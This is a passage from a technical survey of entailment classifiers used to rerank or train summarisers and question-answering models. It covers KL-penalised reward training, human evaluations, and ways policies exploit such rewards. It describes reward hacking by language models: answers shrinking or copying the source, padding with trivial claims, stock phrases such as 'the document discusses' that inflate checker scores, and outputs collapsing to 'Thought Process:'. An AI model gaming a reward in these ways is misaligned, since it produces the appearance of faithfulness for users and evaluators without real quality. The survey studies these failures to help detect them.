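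The labels in the news dataset changed most. Of the 94 claims sampled, 47 were labeled "unsupported" at first and only 21 afterwards. Bad labels may therefore be one reason scores on this dataset haven't risen since 2024.

It also has only 57 unsupported claims. Getting one more of them right raises a system's balanced accuracy on this dataset by about 0.9 points and its average over all eleven datasets by 0.08, which is more than GauntletScore's 0.06 lead over nimble-v4-max.

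## What happens when an entailment score selects or trains a text generator?

Developers can use a checker's entailment score to choose which of several summaries a reader gets, or to train the summariser. Both uses favour high-scoring summaries, including those that the checker wrongly accepts. An error rate that is tolerable in grading finished summaries, where mistakes affect only the grades, can therefore do more damage here.

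### Choosing among candidate summaries

*Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) tested the simpler use, called reranking. Many summarisers use beam search, which extends several partial summaries at once and keeps the most probable ones. This produces a list of complete candidates, from which the summariser normally outputs the most probable. Falke and colleagues instead chose the candidate with the highest entailment score, calculated with the max-and-mean rule that SummaC later adopted.

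They sampled five candidates for each of 200 news articles and had crowd workers label all 1,000 summaries. A summary counted as incorrect if any of its sentences was incorrect. The test used the 107 articles whose five candidates included both a correct and an incorrect summary. The last two columns show how often reranking replaced an incorrect top choice with a correct one, and the reverse.

| Ranking method | Trained on | Incorrect top choices | Improved | Worsened |
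|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser's own order | – | 42.1% | – | – |
| Random order | – | 50.7% | 16 | 26 |
| Decomposable attention | SNLI | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | MultiNLI | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| ESIM | SNLI | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| InferSent | MultiNLI | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |

Reranking clearly helped only with BERT. If reranking with BERT had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur about once in 60 tries. The splits for ESIM and InferSent are consistent with chance. Accuracy on NLI test pairs was a poor guide to success at reranking. The shortcut-stacked encoders scored 3.4 points higher than InferSent on MultiNLI, but they made the summaries slightly worse, while InferSent made them slightly better.

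Falke and colleagues then reranked summaries of 100 articles from the test set. They did not have the fine-tuned BERT for this test, so they used ESIM to choose among all 100 candidates in the beam. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%.

The two experiments differ in more than the classifier, so they don't show that BERT's improvement would have disappeared on the test set. The 107 validation articles all had a correct candidate, so a perfect classifier would have reduced the errors to zero. Nobody knows how many of the test articles had one. The summariser's own choice was also right more often on the test articles, so reranking had fewer errors to fix and more chances to replace a correct summary with an incorrect one.

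A larger pool of candidate summaries contains more incorrect ones that the classifier could mistakenly give a near-perfect score, just as a longer document contains more sentences that could seem to support a false claim.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured a similar effect with reward models trained on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. One reward model chose the best of several summaries, and other reward models, pretrained separately but trained on the same preferences, also scored the winner. The model that made the choice scored the winner 0.25 points higher than the other models did when there were four candidates and 0.56 points higher when there were 64, so its score overstates the winner's quality more as the pool grows.

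ESIM improved 11 of the test summaries and worsened 14, a difference that could easily be chance. It also made no detectable difference on the validation articles. The safest conclusion is that selecting summaries with this SNLI-trained classifier didn't help, and that nobody tested the better classifier under the harder conditions.

### A false sentence that every classifier accepted

One of the articles reports that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife had opened for inspection a day after his death. A correct candidate sentence stated that the home was built for the couple. An incorrect one read "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing." These are the entailment scores:

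| Classifier | Correct sentence | Incorrect sentence |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 34% | 99% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | 54% | 99% |
| Decomposable attention | 86% | 96% |
| ESIM | 94% | 96% |
| BERT | 99% | 96% |

Every word of the false sentence appears in the article's sentence, in the same order. Falke and colleagues point to the overlap heuristics that McCoy and colleagues had described. BERT ranked the two sentences correctly, but by only three points. A checker with a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted both.

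To avoid the complications of scoring whole summaries, Falke and colleagues also collected 373 article sentences, each paired with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. BERT scored the correct sentence higher 64.1% of the time and ESIM did so 67.6% of the time, while people chose it 83.9% of the time. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) reported that a checker based on generating and answering questions beat both classifiers on this test.

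NLI classifiers improved quickly too. In *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, Barrantes and Herudek (2020) repeated the test and got 71.3% with their own MultiNLI-trained BERT and 78.6% with RoBERTa. Adding ANLI to the training data raised RoBERTa to 82.6%, close to the human figure. In about two thirds of its remaining errors, the correct sentence scored at least 90% as high as the incorrect one. These were near-ties, but reranking picks the higher score however small the lead.

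### Rewards that used a reference summary

Training a summariser on an entailment score changes what it writes, while a reranker can only pick from summaries already written. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, trained a summariser this way, using scores from a classifier trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The classifier used decomposable attention, the design that later did no better than random order in the reranking test.

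Pasunuru and Bansal used the reference summary, which a person had written for the article, as the premise. The classifier scored each generated sentence against the whole reference, and the reward was based on the average score. If the article entails the reference and the reference entails the generated sentence, then the article entails that sentence too. Using the full article as the premise worked less well, most likely because the classifier had not been trained on such long premises.

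Using the reference avoids the length problem, but a generated sentence can then be faithful to the article and still score badly because the reference leaves out the fact it states. If the reference for the council story mentions only the vote, it doesn't entail a correct sentence about the cost of the bridge. The reward therefore partly measures whether the summariser chose the same facts as the person who wrote the reference.

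Very short sentences also got misleadingly high entailment scores. To counter this, Pasunuru and Bansal multiplied the average score by a length factor:

$$\text{reward} = \text{average entailment score} \times \frac{\text{tokens in the generated summary}}{\text{tokens in the reference summary}}$$

With a 60-token reference, a ten-token summary that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0.15, while a 60-token summary that scores 0.6 gets 0.6. As written, the length factor has no upper limit, so a summary longer than the reference gets a bonus.

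The entailment reward had only a small effect on entailment. The classifier's average score for the generated summaries rose from 27.2% to 29.0%, but training on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference, had already raised it to 28.2% without an entailment reward. People preferred the final system to an earlier summariser on relevance, by 55 summaries to 34. However, that system also had a reward for including important words, and "relevance" covered importance and repetition as well as correctness. Falke and colleagues objected that the experiments did not measure whether the summaries had become more correct.

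### Rewarding entailment by the article itself

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, dropped the reference summary and used the whole article as the premise. Their main dataset was XSum, about 200,000 BBC news articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary and the rest as the source. Opening sentences often contain facts that the source doesn't repeat. An earlier study found that the source entails only 20% of these sentences, so a summariser that learns to imitate them also learns to add unsupported details.

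Roit and colleagues began with such a summariser, a T5 model with 11 billion parameters. In each training step, it wrote summaries of some articles, and an NLI classifier scored each summary against its article. The classifier was the ANLI-trained one from *TRUE*, also with 11 billion parameters. The last token of each summary received the logarithm of the entailment score as its reward, and every other token received zero. Training then raised the probability of the tokens in summaries that did better than expected and lowered it for those in summaries that did worse.

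An entailment reward alone gives no credit for being informative. Roit and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the original summariser. For a given article, let $p(y)$ be the entailment score of summary $y$, $\pi(y)$ the probability that the policy writes it, and $\pi_0(y)$ the probability that the original summariser would have written it. The total reward is

$$R(y) = (1-\alpha)\log p(y) - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

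The second term is negative when the policy is more likely than the original to write $y$. The log ratio averaged over the policy's summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the original, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between entailment and staying close to the original.

### What the ideal policy would write

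One can work out exactly which policy maximises this reward. Write $k = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$ and divide the average reward by $\alpha$, which doesn't change which policy is best:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[k\log p(y) - \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y)\,p(y)^k}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

Now define a new policy by multiplying each original probability by $p(y)^k$ and dividing by a constant $Z$ so that the results add up to one:

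$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,p(y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

Substituting it into the previous line gives

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] = \log Z - \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The constant $\log Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains the general result that, for any reward $r$ and penalty weight $\beta$, the best policy is the original policy multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. Here $r = \log p$ and $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

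Roit and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$, which gives an exponent of 4, and $\alpha = 0.1$, which gives 9. The table shows how much each setting favours the higher-scoring of two summaries that the original summariser was equally likely to write.

| Entailment scores | Preference at $\alpha = 0.2$ | Preference at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 against 0.5 | 10.5 times | 198 times |
| 0.99 against 0.9 | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
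| 0.5 against 0.05 | 10,000 times | 1 billion times |

The reward mostly eliminates summaries with low scores. Raising a score beyond about 0.9 makes little difference. If removing a doubtful detail raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9, the removal is worthwhile at $\alpha = 0.1$ unless the original summariser assigned the shorter version a probability at least 198 times lower than the longer one's.

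This pressure does not make a false summary less likely if the classifier accepts it, and may even make it more likely. If InferSent's scores for the two sentences about the Fraser home were used in this reward, the ideal policy at $\alpha = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of the false sentence over the true one by about 15,000. With BERT's scores, it would shift the odds towards the true sentence, but only by a factor of 1.3.

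Without the penalty, the best policy would write only the highest-scoring summary, or choose among those tied for the highest score. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even with a perfect reward. With an entailment reward, a single sentence copied from the article could score highest.

Training only approximates the ideal policy. Roit and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, and the results also depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the summaries are. Their two main models used a temperature of 1 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a temperature of 0.3 with $\alpha = 0.2$, so the differences between them don't come from $\alpha$ alone.

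### What the classifier and the human raters found

The classifier judged summaries of every article in the XSum test set. For 100 of those articles, three people rated each summary, answering yes or no to whether the article supported everything in the summary, whether the summary captured the main idea, and whether it was free of unnecessary detail. "Filtered" means ordinary training on only the reference summaries that the classifier accepted.

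| Training | Entailed, by the classifier | Fully supported, by raters | Main idea | Concise | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Filtered | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

Training with $\alpha = 0.1$ raised the share of summaries that raters found fully supported by 29 points, more than doubling it. Roit and colleagues give margins of about 5 to 6 points for these figures, treating all 300 ratings as independent. Three people rating the same summary tend to agree, so the real margins could be as wide as 9 or 10 points, which is still far less than the gain. Scores on a question-answering metric not used in training also rose, from 41.1 to 54.8.

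With $\alpha = 0.1$, the raters' scores rose almost as much (29.3 points) as the classifier's (30.7 points). If the policy had mainly learned to exploit the classifier's errors, the raters' scores should have risen much less. With $\alpha = 0.2$, however, they rose by only 11.7 points, compared with 19.2 for the classifier's, so the close match at $\alpha = 0.1$ may be partly luck. The comparison is also limited because the raters judged only 100 articles, while the classifier scored more than 11,000.

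The classifier's acceptance rate was 36.6 points higher than the raters' before training and 38.1 points higher after. Part of this gap reflects the raters' strictness, since they were instructed to answer "no" for any slight deviation. If the classifier accepted about the same share of summaries on the 100 rated articles as on the full test set, it must have accepted at least half of the summaries that raters found unsupported before training, and at least 88% of them after training with $\alpha = 0.1$. Training reduced the number of unsupported summaries, but the classifier accepted most of those that remained, so further training on the same score would have had little left to correct.

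This matches what Roit and colleagues found by reading the errors. By majority vote, 39 of the 100 summaries from their best model had unsupported content. Of these, 28 added a small detail, usually a name, number, place or job title. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. The classifier accepted most of these 28 summaries, possibly because it relied on facts it learned in pretraining. Another five summaries contradicted the article, and five contained larger inventions.

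Invented details of this kind are neutral claims, so the errors that remained after training involve the distinction between entailment and neutral, which SNLI's annotators also found hard to make.

### Safer because shorter

The policy made its summaries more consistent largely by writing less. Roit and colleagues followed the summaries of 200 articles through training with $\alpha = 0.2$ and examined 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict changed, mostly from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them, the new version left out a detail. One early summary reported that police had arrested two people "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy died at a water park, and a later version dropped the suspicion. In 13 cases, the policy replaced something specific with something broader, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" had later "returned to Earth". It changed the main claim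 in 16 cases and swapped one person or thing for another in 8. (Some summaries changed in more than one way.)

Leaving out details is not necessarily reward hacking. The original summariser had learned to add details that the article doesn't support, and the researchers wanted to remove them. Raters also found that the shorter summaries captured the main idea more often. ROUGE fell, but this is not much of a concern, because ROUGE measures overlap with XSum's reference summaries, and raters found only 23.6% of those fully supported.

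The policy also did not resort to copying. A measure of the average length of copied passages rose only from 0.79 to 0.98. The share of summary words that also appear in the article rose from 69% to 75%, as one would expect if the policy was inventing less.

Roit and colleagues repeated the training with $\alpha = 0.2$ on T5 models of 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. The classifier's acceptance rate rose for all three. The two larger models' summaries changed only slightly in length, but the smallest model hacked the reward by shortening its summaries to half the length of the references.

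Roit and colleagues suggest two reasons. A larger policy may be better able to satisfy both the reward and the penalty. The penalty also refers to the original summariser, which is the same size as the policy, and a larger summariser may be better at assigning low probability to uninformative summaries. In the formula, a weak $\pi_0$ gives too much probability to stunted summaries, and the factor $p^4$ then increases their share. The smallest model didn't always collapse, though. In another run, for which they set a low sampling temperature to keep training stable, its summaries averaged 17.7 tokens, compared with 20.5 before training.

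### How far this applies to SNLI and MultiNLI

These results don't show what would happen with a reward from an SNLI or MultiNLI classifier, because Roit and colleagues used a classifier trained on ANLI that was about thirty times the size of RoBERTa. The MultiNLI classifier in the experiments by Mishra and colleagues seems to have rejected nearly every claim about a whole article, and a reward from such a classifier would give the policy very little useful information. Pasunuru and Bansal's disappointing results with full articles as premises are the closest direct evidence, and they suggest the same.

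XSum is also an easy case in some respects. Its articles average about 430 words and its summaries 23 (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*). Each summary is one sentence, so the classifier has only one short hypothesis to judge. If a summary had ten sentences, a single score at the last token would give the policy no indication of which sentence was wrong.

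Roit and colleagues also trained a summariser on a dataset of Reddit posts, but its summaries are short too. The classifier already accepted 94.1% of the original summariser's output, and training raised that to 99.4%. A summariser trained on human preferences scored 94.6%. That comparison favours the entailment-trained model, because it was trained to satisfy the same classifier that scored it. Its lead was smaller on the question-answering metric, at 77.6 to 74.2, and no human raters checked whether the posts supported these summaries.

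### Later experiments

The closest replication is by Eisenstein and colleagues, who also trained XSum summarisers with rewards from ANLI classifiers. Their policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, and their reward classifiers had at most 3 billion. The summaries quickly became shorter, and fewer of them contained numbers. This happened with each classifier alone, and combining five did not prevent it.

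In the study by Roit and colleagues, a policy of the same size kept its summaries close to their original length. A weaker KL penalty may explain the difference, since Eisenstein and colleagues' example of the shortening uses a KL weight of 0.03. If their reward was also the logarithm of the entailment score, the exponent on that score in the ideal policy would be about 33, compared with 4 in the earlier experiment. The policy would then favor a score of 0.9 over 0.5 by more than 100 million to one. The smaller reward classifiers may also have contributed.

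Eisenstein and colleagues count the loss of numbers as reward hacking. That may be too harsh, since Roit and colleagues' summariser tended to invent numbers, among other details, and a summary is better without an invented number. Deciding between these interpretations would require human ratings of the XSum summaries, like those Roit and colleagues collected.

Ye and colleagues used entailment scores more cautiously on XSum and the Reddit posts. They had the summariser write two similar summaries of each article, then scored both with the learned version of SummaC and with a measure of how similar each summary was to the article. They discarded the pair if the two methods ranked the summaries differently. They trained on the remaining pairs by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred summary relative to the other without a separate reward model. Factual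 consistency improved for four quite different language models, and training remained stable. The evidence for the improvement comes mainly from automatic metrics and ChatGPT's judgements.

Entailment rewards have worked less well for longer outputs. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters to answer questions from supplied passages. The reward was the share of sentences in the answer that a MiniCheck model classified as supported. Training raised this share from 87.1% to 98.9%, but it also raised the proportion of copied text from 38.8% to 72.8% and shortened the average answer from 74 words to 14. With a KL penalty, copying stayed close to its original level, but the average answer still shrank to 60 words, and the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 6.1% to 14.7%.

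## How does a trained model exploit an entailment reward, and how can that be detected?

The policy trained by Pham and colleagues raised its reward by copying passages and writing very little, and most of the sentences the classifier accepted were supported. A policy can also raise its reward by writing unsupported sentences that the classifier accepts. A more accurate classifier would reject those sentences, but it would still accept copied ones.

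### Errors that a policy can learn to produce

Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts 20% of unsupported summaries and wrongly rejects 10% of supported ones, and that these errors fall at random. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, supported summaries earn 0.9 on average and unsupported ones 0.2. Training algorithms usually compare each output with others for the same prompt, so what matters is the difference between the two averages:

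$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Here $\rho^+$ is the share of unsupported outputs that the classifier accepts, and $\rho^-$ is the share of supported outputs that it rejects. In the example $J$ is 0.7, so training still favours supported summaries, but more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses $J$ to model noisy rewards. When $J$ is zero the reward carries no information, and when $J$ is negative the reward trains the policy to favour unsupported outputs.

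*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards, most of them in mathematics or code. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct.

Systematic errors in a reward depend on some property of the output, which a policy can learn to reproduce. In arithmetic tasks, researchers rigged the checker to accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a trigger like this worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the policy used it before training, since training can't reinforce something the policy never writes.

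An NLI classifier gives the same pair of texts the same score every time, so none of its errors are random. But many of them depend on so many details of the wording that a policy is unlikely to find a pattern, and those should act much like random errors. A policy is more likely to find a simple pattern, such as the classifier accepting any sentence made of the article's own words.

Random errors can also do harm. A Llama model collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of its rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that five improved training algorithms did no better than the standard one on noisy data. But Gupta and Joshi point out that the wrong labels in that study were the model's own wrong answers, so the errors weren't random.

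Picking the best of several outputs is a different matter from training. Suppose 1% of a summariser's outputs are of a kind that wrongly gets the top score. The chance that 100 candidates include at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

If about 1% of a summariser's outputs are bad but score highly, the chance that at least one appears is about 10% among 10 candidates and over 99% among 500. The bad candidate then wins unless a good one scores just as high. This is true whether the classifier's errors are random or systematic, so random errors can hurt selection too. Selection doesn't change the summariser, so the next batch will again contain about 1% of such outputs, but training makes them more common. Under the formula for the ideal policy with the reward used by Roit and colleagues and $\alpha = 0.1$, their share grows from 1% to about 48% if they score 0.99 and all other outputs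 score 0.6.

### Exploits that a perfect classifier would still reward

The simplest way for a model to exploit an entailment reward is to say little. If a news story reports that the council approved a bridge, "The council met on Tuesday" is fully supported but nearly useless. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, note that a model can write one correct fact far more easily than fifty without a mistake, though both answers would have perfect precision (the share of claims that are supported). In the experiment by Pham and colleagues, when the answers shrank to 14 words, the share of expected short answers they contained fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

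Copying is almost as easy. In human labels of machine-written answers, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of those they copied. If $s_a$ is the support rate of self-written sentences, $s_c$ that of copied ones and $\rho$ the share of sentences that are copied, the average reward is

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

With the human figures, increasing the copied share from 40% to 90% raises the reward from 0.92 to 0.97, even though the model is no better at writing supported sentences of its own.

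Blocking one of these exploits can lead the model to use another more often. When Pham and colleagues penalized copying in the reward, the copied share fell from 38.8% to 11.8%, but the policy then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. The share of sentences that the question alone would support also rose, from 21.5% to 67.4%. An example of such a sentence is "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

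When the reward is an average over claims, a model can raise it by padding a summary with supported claims. Suppose a summary says that the council approved the bridge and that the vote was unanimous, and the second claim is invented. Half of its claims are supported. Adding three supported claims, that the council is a public body, that it holds votes and that it met on Tuesday, raises the share to 80% without removing the invented one.

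Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, measured how much padding can raise a factuality score. They fine-tuned two language models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts, then scored the biographies with FActScore, which splits a text into claims and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. The last column shows the score after their filter, also called CORE, removed trivial and repeated claims.

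| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters), ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2, a 2019 model, has little information about most of these people, yet its obvious facts scored 28 points higher than Mistral's real biographies. In another test, Jiang and colleagues put false statements into biographies and then added padding, and the corrupted versions could outscore the clean ones. They trained their models on deliberately bad examples instead of with a reward, so the results show that padding raises scores but not how readily a policy trained on the reward would learn to pad.

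CORE itself relies on NLI classifiers trained on MultiNLI and other corpora. It uses them to drop any claim that another claim entails and to give little weight to claims that follow from statements like "this is a person". Both jobs involve pairs of short sentences, which suit these classifiers much better than whole documents do.

### Exploits that depend on the classifier's mistakes

A policy can also combine the source's words into a false claim. One summariser did this in a sentence about the Fraser home, and four of the five classifiers tested by Falke and colleagues scored that sentence above the correct one. The summariser was trained without an entailment reward, so the example shows that this exploit is possible but not how often a policy trained on such a reward would use it.

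Some classifiers accept facts learned in pretraining even when the source doesn't support them, as probably happened when the summariser of Roit and colleagues called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested a prompted GPT-4o-mini for this weakness, using Wikipedia articles and versions rewritten to support a false claim. Given a rewritten article, the model should score the false claim above the true one, because the article supports only the false claim. The model got the order wrong in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the original articles. That error rate is low for grading, but the errors follow a pattern that a policy could learn to exploit by adding well-known facts whether or not the source mentions them.

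*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) addresses this with a reward model that judges separately whether the source supports a sentence and whether the sentence is true. One of the model's four categories is "unfaithful but correct".

A policy can also exploit truncation. Suppose the last paragraph of the story reports that a judge has suspended the council's decision, but the classifier receives only the first 512 tokens. It may accept "Work on the bridge can begin", because nothing in its input contradicts the claim. It will also tend to reject correct claims about the judge. Training on its scores should therefore make the policy favour the beginning of each document over later corrections and exceptions. This is a prediction from how truncation works, not a measured result. The effect would probably be worse in contracts than in news.

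### Edits that raise the score without changing the facts

Ramprasad and Wallace also looked for text that raises scores regardless of the source. They searched the 20% of summaries that each checker scored highest for unusually common two-word phrases, and built the fragment "the document discusses" from these phrases. They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document.

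Neither is a summary, yet when submitted alone, they scored on average over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries with the learned version of SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval (a T5 model that rates texts by answering yes-or-no questions). Added to the end of a real summary, they raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15. When people corrected a factual error, the checkers' scores rose by about the same amount, except SummaC's, which didn't rise. In the most striking example, which the researchers say they picked for effect, MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has a "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

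Reward training changes what the policy writes, and shifts it towards odd text if odd text scores well. How these checkers score such text therefore matters, even though nobody designed them for it. It matters less when they only grade ordinary summaries.

Adding a random sentence from the source to an inconsistent summary also often raised the score as much as correcting the summary did. GPT-4o-mini's scores changed much less after any of these edits.

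Mujahid and colleagues ran similar tests on summaries of long documents, using GPT-4o to make seven kinds of edits that should preserve the facts. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when legal summaries were paraphrased or condensed. MiniCheck's scores were mostly stable but fell when wording was replaced with an equivalent negation, such as "did not fail" for "succeeded". Nobody checked by hand that every edit preserved the facts. If the drops are errors, these wrongly low scores also matter for training, because a reward that marks down faithful paraphrases further encourages copying from the source.

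Large language models can also be fooled when they act as judges. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock opening phrases made Llama-3-70B accept up to 80.6% of wrong answers on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. In a training run against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

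Those judges were checking answers to questions, mainly in mathematics. On that task, verifiers that output only a score resisted simple tricks better than those that write out a verdict, whereas Ramprasad and Wallace found the opposite for summaries. The most likely explanation is that each verifier has different triggers. If so, resistance to the triggers that work on one verifier is poor evidence of resistance to those that work on another.

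### Rewards for long answers since 2025

Newer rewards for long-form factuality mostly check claims one by one with a large language model, and add terms to discourage the cheap exploits. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama to answer questions without a source document. A larger Llama split each answer into claims and compared each claim with Google search results, a method called VeriScore. If $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number that the search results support, the reward is

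$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,B$$

where $B$ is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term measures precision, the second detail and the third relevance and general quality. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

| Reward terms | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
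|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term without the relevance term improved precision and more than doubled the gain in supported claims, from 6.5 to 14.8, but the answers got worse because the policy filled them with general facts that had little to do with the question. Every factuality score looked excellent in an early run, but when asked who Leon Wildes is, the model called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

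The precision reward alone didn't shorten the answers, which is a little surprising because the researchers warn that such rewards do. The $+1$ in the denominator may be why. They added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also favors longer answers when every claim is correct, since one correct claim out of one scores 0.5 and fifty out of fifty scores 0.98.

The gains come with two caveats. The evaluation also used VeriScore, though with different models inside it, and nobody rated the answers by hand.

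*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaces partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward. The reward is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the whole answer and the retrieved web pages, and 0 if it finds any, so padding can't make up for an error. In the paper's main comparison, the share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 76.2% to 45.8% with this reward and to 51.7% with a VeriScore reward. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4% with the all-or-nothing reward and by 22.8% with VeriScore.

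The policy kept nearly the same number of correct claims, even though an all-or-nothing reward seems to invite very short answers. A KL penalty helped keep it close to the original model, and the researchers stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. A summary can still earn the full reward with an invented detail that no retrieved page mentions, such as the council's unanimous vote, because the verifier looks only for contradictions.

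Pham and colleagues changed the training algorithm to discourage copying. The usual algorithm gives every sentence in an answer the same credit, so it reinforces a copied sentence almost as often as a well-supported original one. Theirs credits each sentence separately, and only if less than half of it matches the passages in runs of five or more words, the passages support it, and the question alone doesn't. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate of original sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones per answer rose by 46%. Human annotators found 24.8% of the trained model's sentences unsupported, down from 33.2%. However, the method counts a close paraphrase as original, and it makes the model less likely to decline to answer, even when the passages don't contain the answer.

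Summarisers need a reward for what they include as well as for what they get right. *SUMONE* (2026), which summarises an AI agent's history, hides parts of the history and has a model reconstruct them from the summary. A judge scores how much of the reconstruction is correct and how much of the hidden text it recovers, so a nearly empty summary would score low on recovery. The reward also subtracts a penalty for length. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts with a general quality score and a length penalty.

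### Have these rewards replaced NLI classifiers?

Language models have largely replaced NLI classifiers for checking long answers against the web. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with two representative rewards, VeriScore and an all-or-nothing reward, both of which use language models as checkers. Practice varies when the model answers from supplied passages. Pham and colleagues used MiniCheck, a specialised descendant of NLI classifiers, while *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) used a 30-billion-parameter language model as judge.

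*MaxIM* (2026) keeps the SNLI labels but replaces the trained classifier with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 3.0 Flash, prompted to mark each claim in a summary as entailed, contradicted or neutral. This is the SNLI task with a much longer premise.

Some systems still use an NLI classifier directly, such as *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026), which uses one to guide a search for well-supported answers. It scores each sentence of an answer against every snippet of evidence, using a weighted sum of the classifier's three probabilities. It then keeps each sentence's highest score and averages these scores over the answer. Contradiction has a large negative weight, but keeping only the highest score can cancel that penalty. Suppose the weights are 1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −10 for contradiction. A sentence that one snippet clearly contradicts scores about −10 against that snippet and about 0 against an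 irrelevant one, so its final score is about 0. The penalty has its full effect only if every snippet contradicts the sentence.

### How to audit an entailment reward

Before training starts, one check is to test the classifier on a few hundred human-labelled claims about documents as long as those it will judge. Each claim is scored against the whole document and again against only the sentences that settle it. A large gap between the two results means that length or irrelevant text is causing errors. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims should be reported separately, because a policy can exploit wrong acceptances, while wrong rejections mostly discourage good outputs. This check can't reveal errors on kinds of text the policy hasn't written yet.

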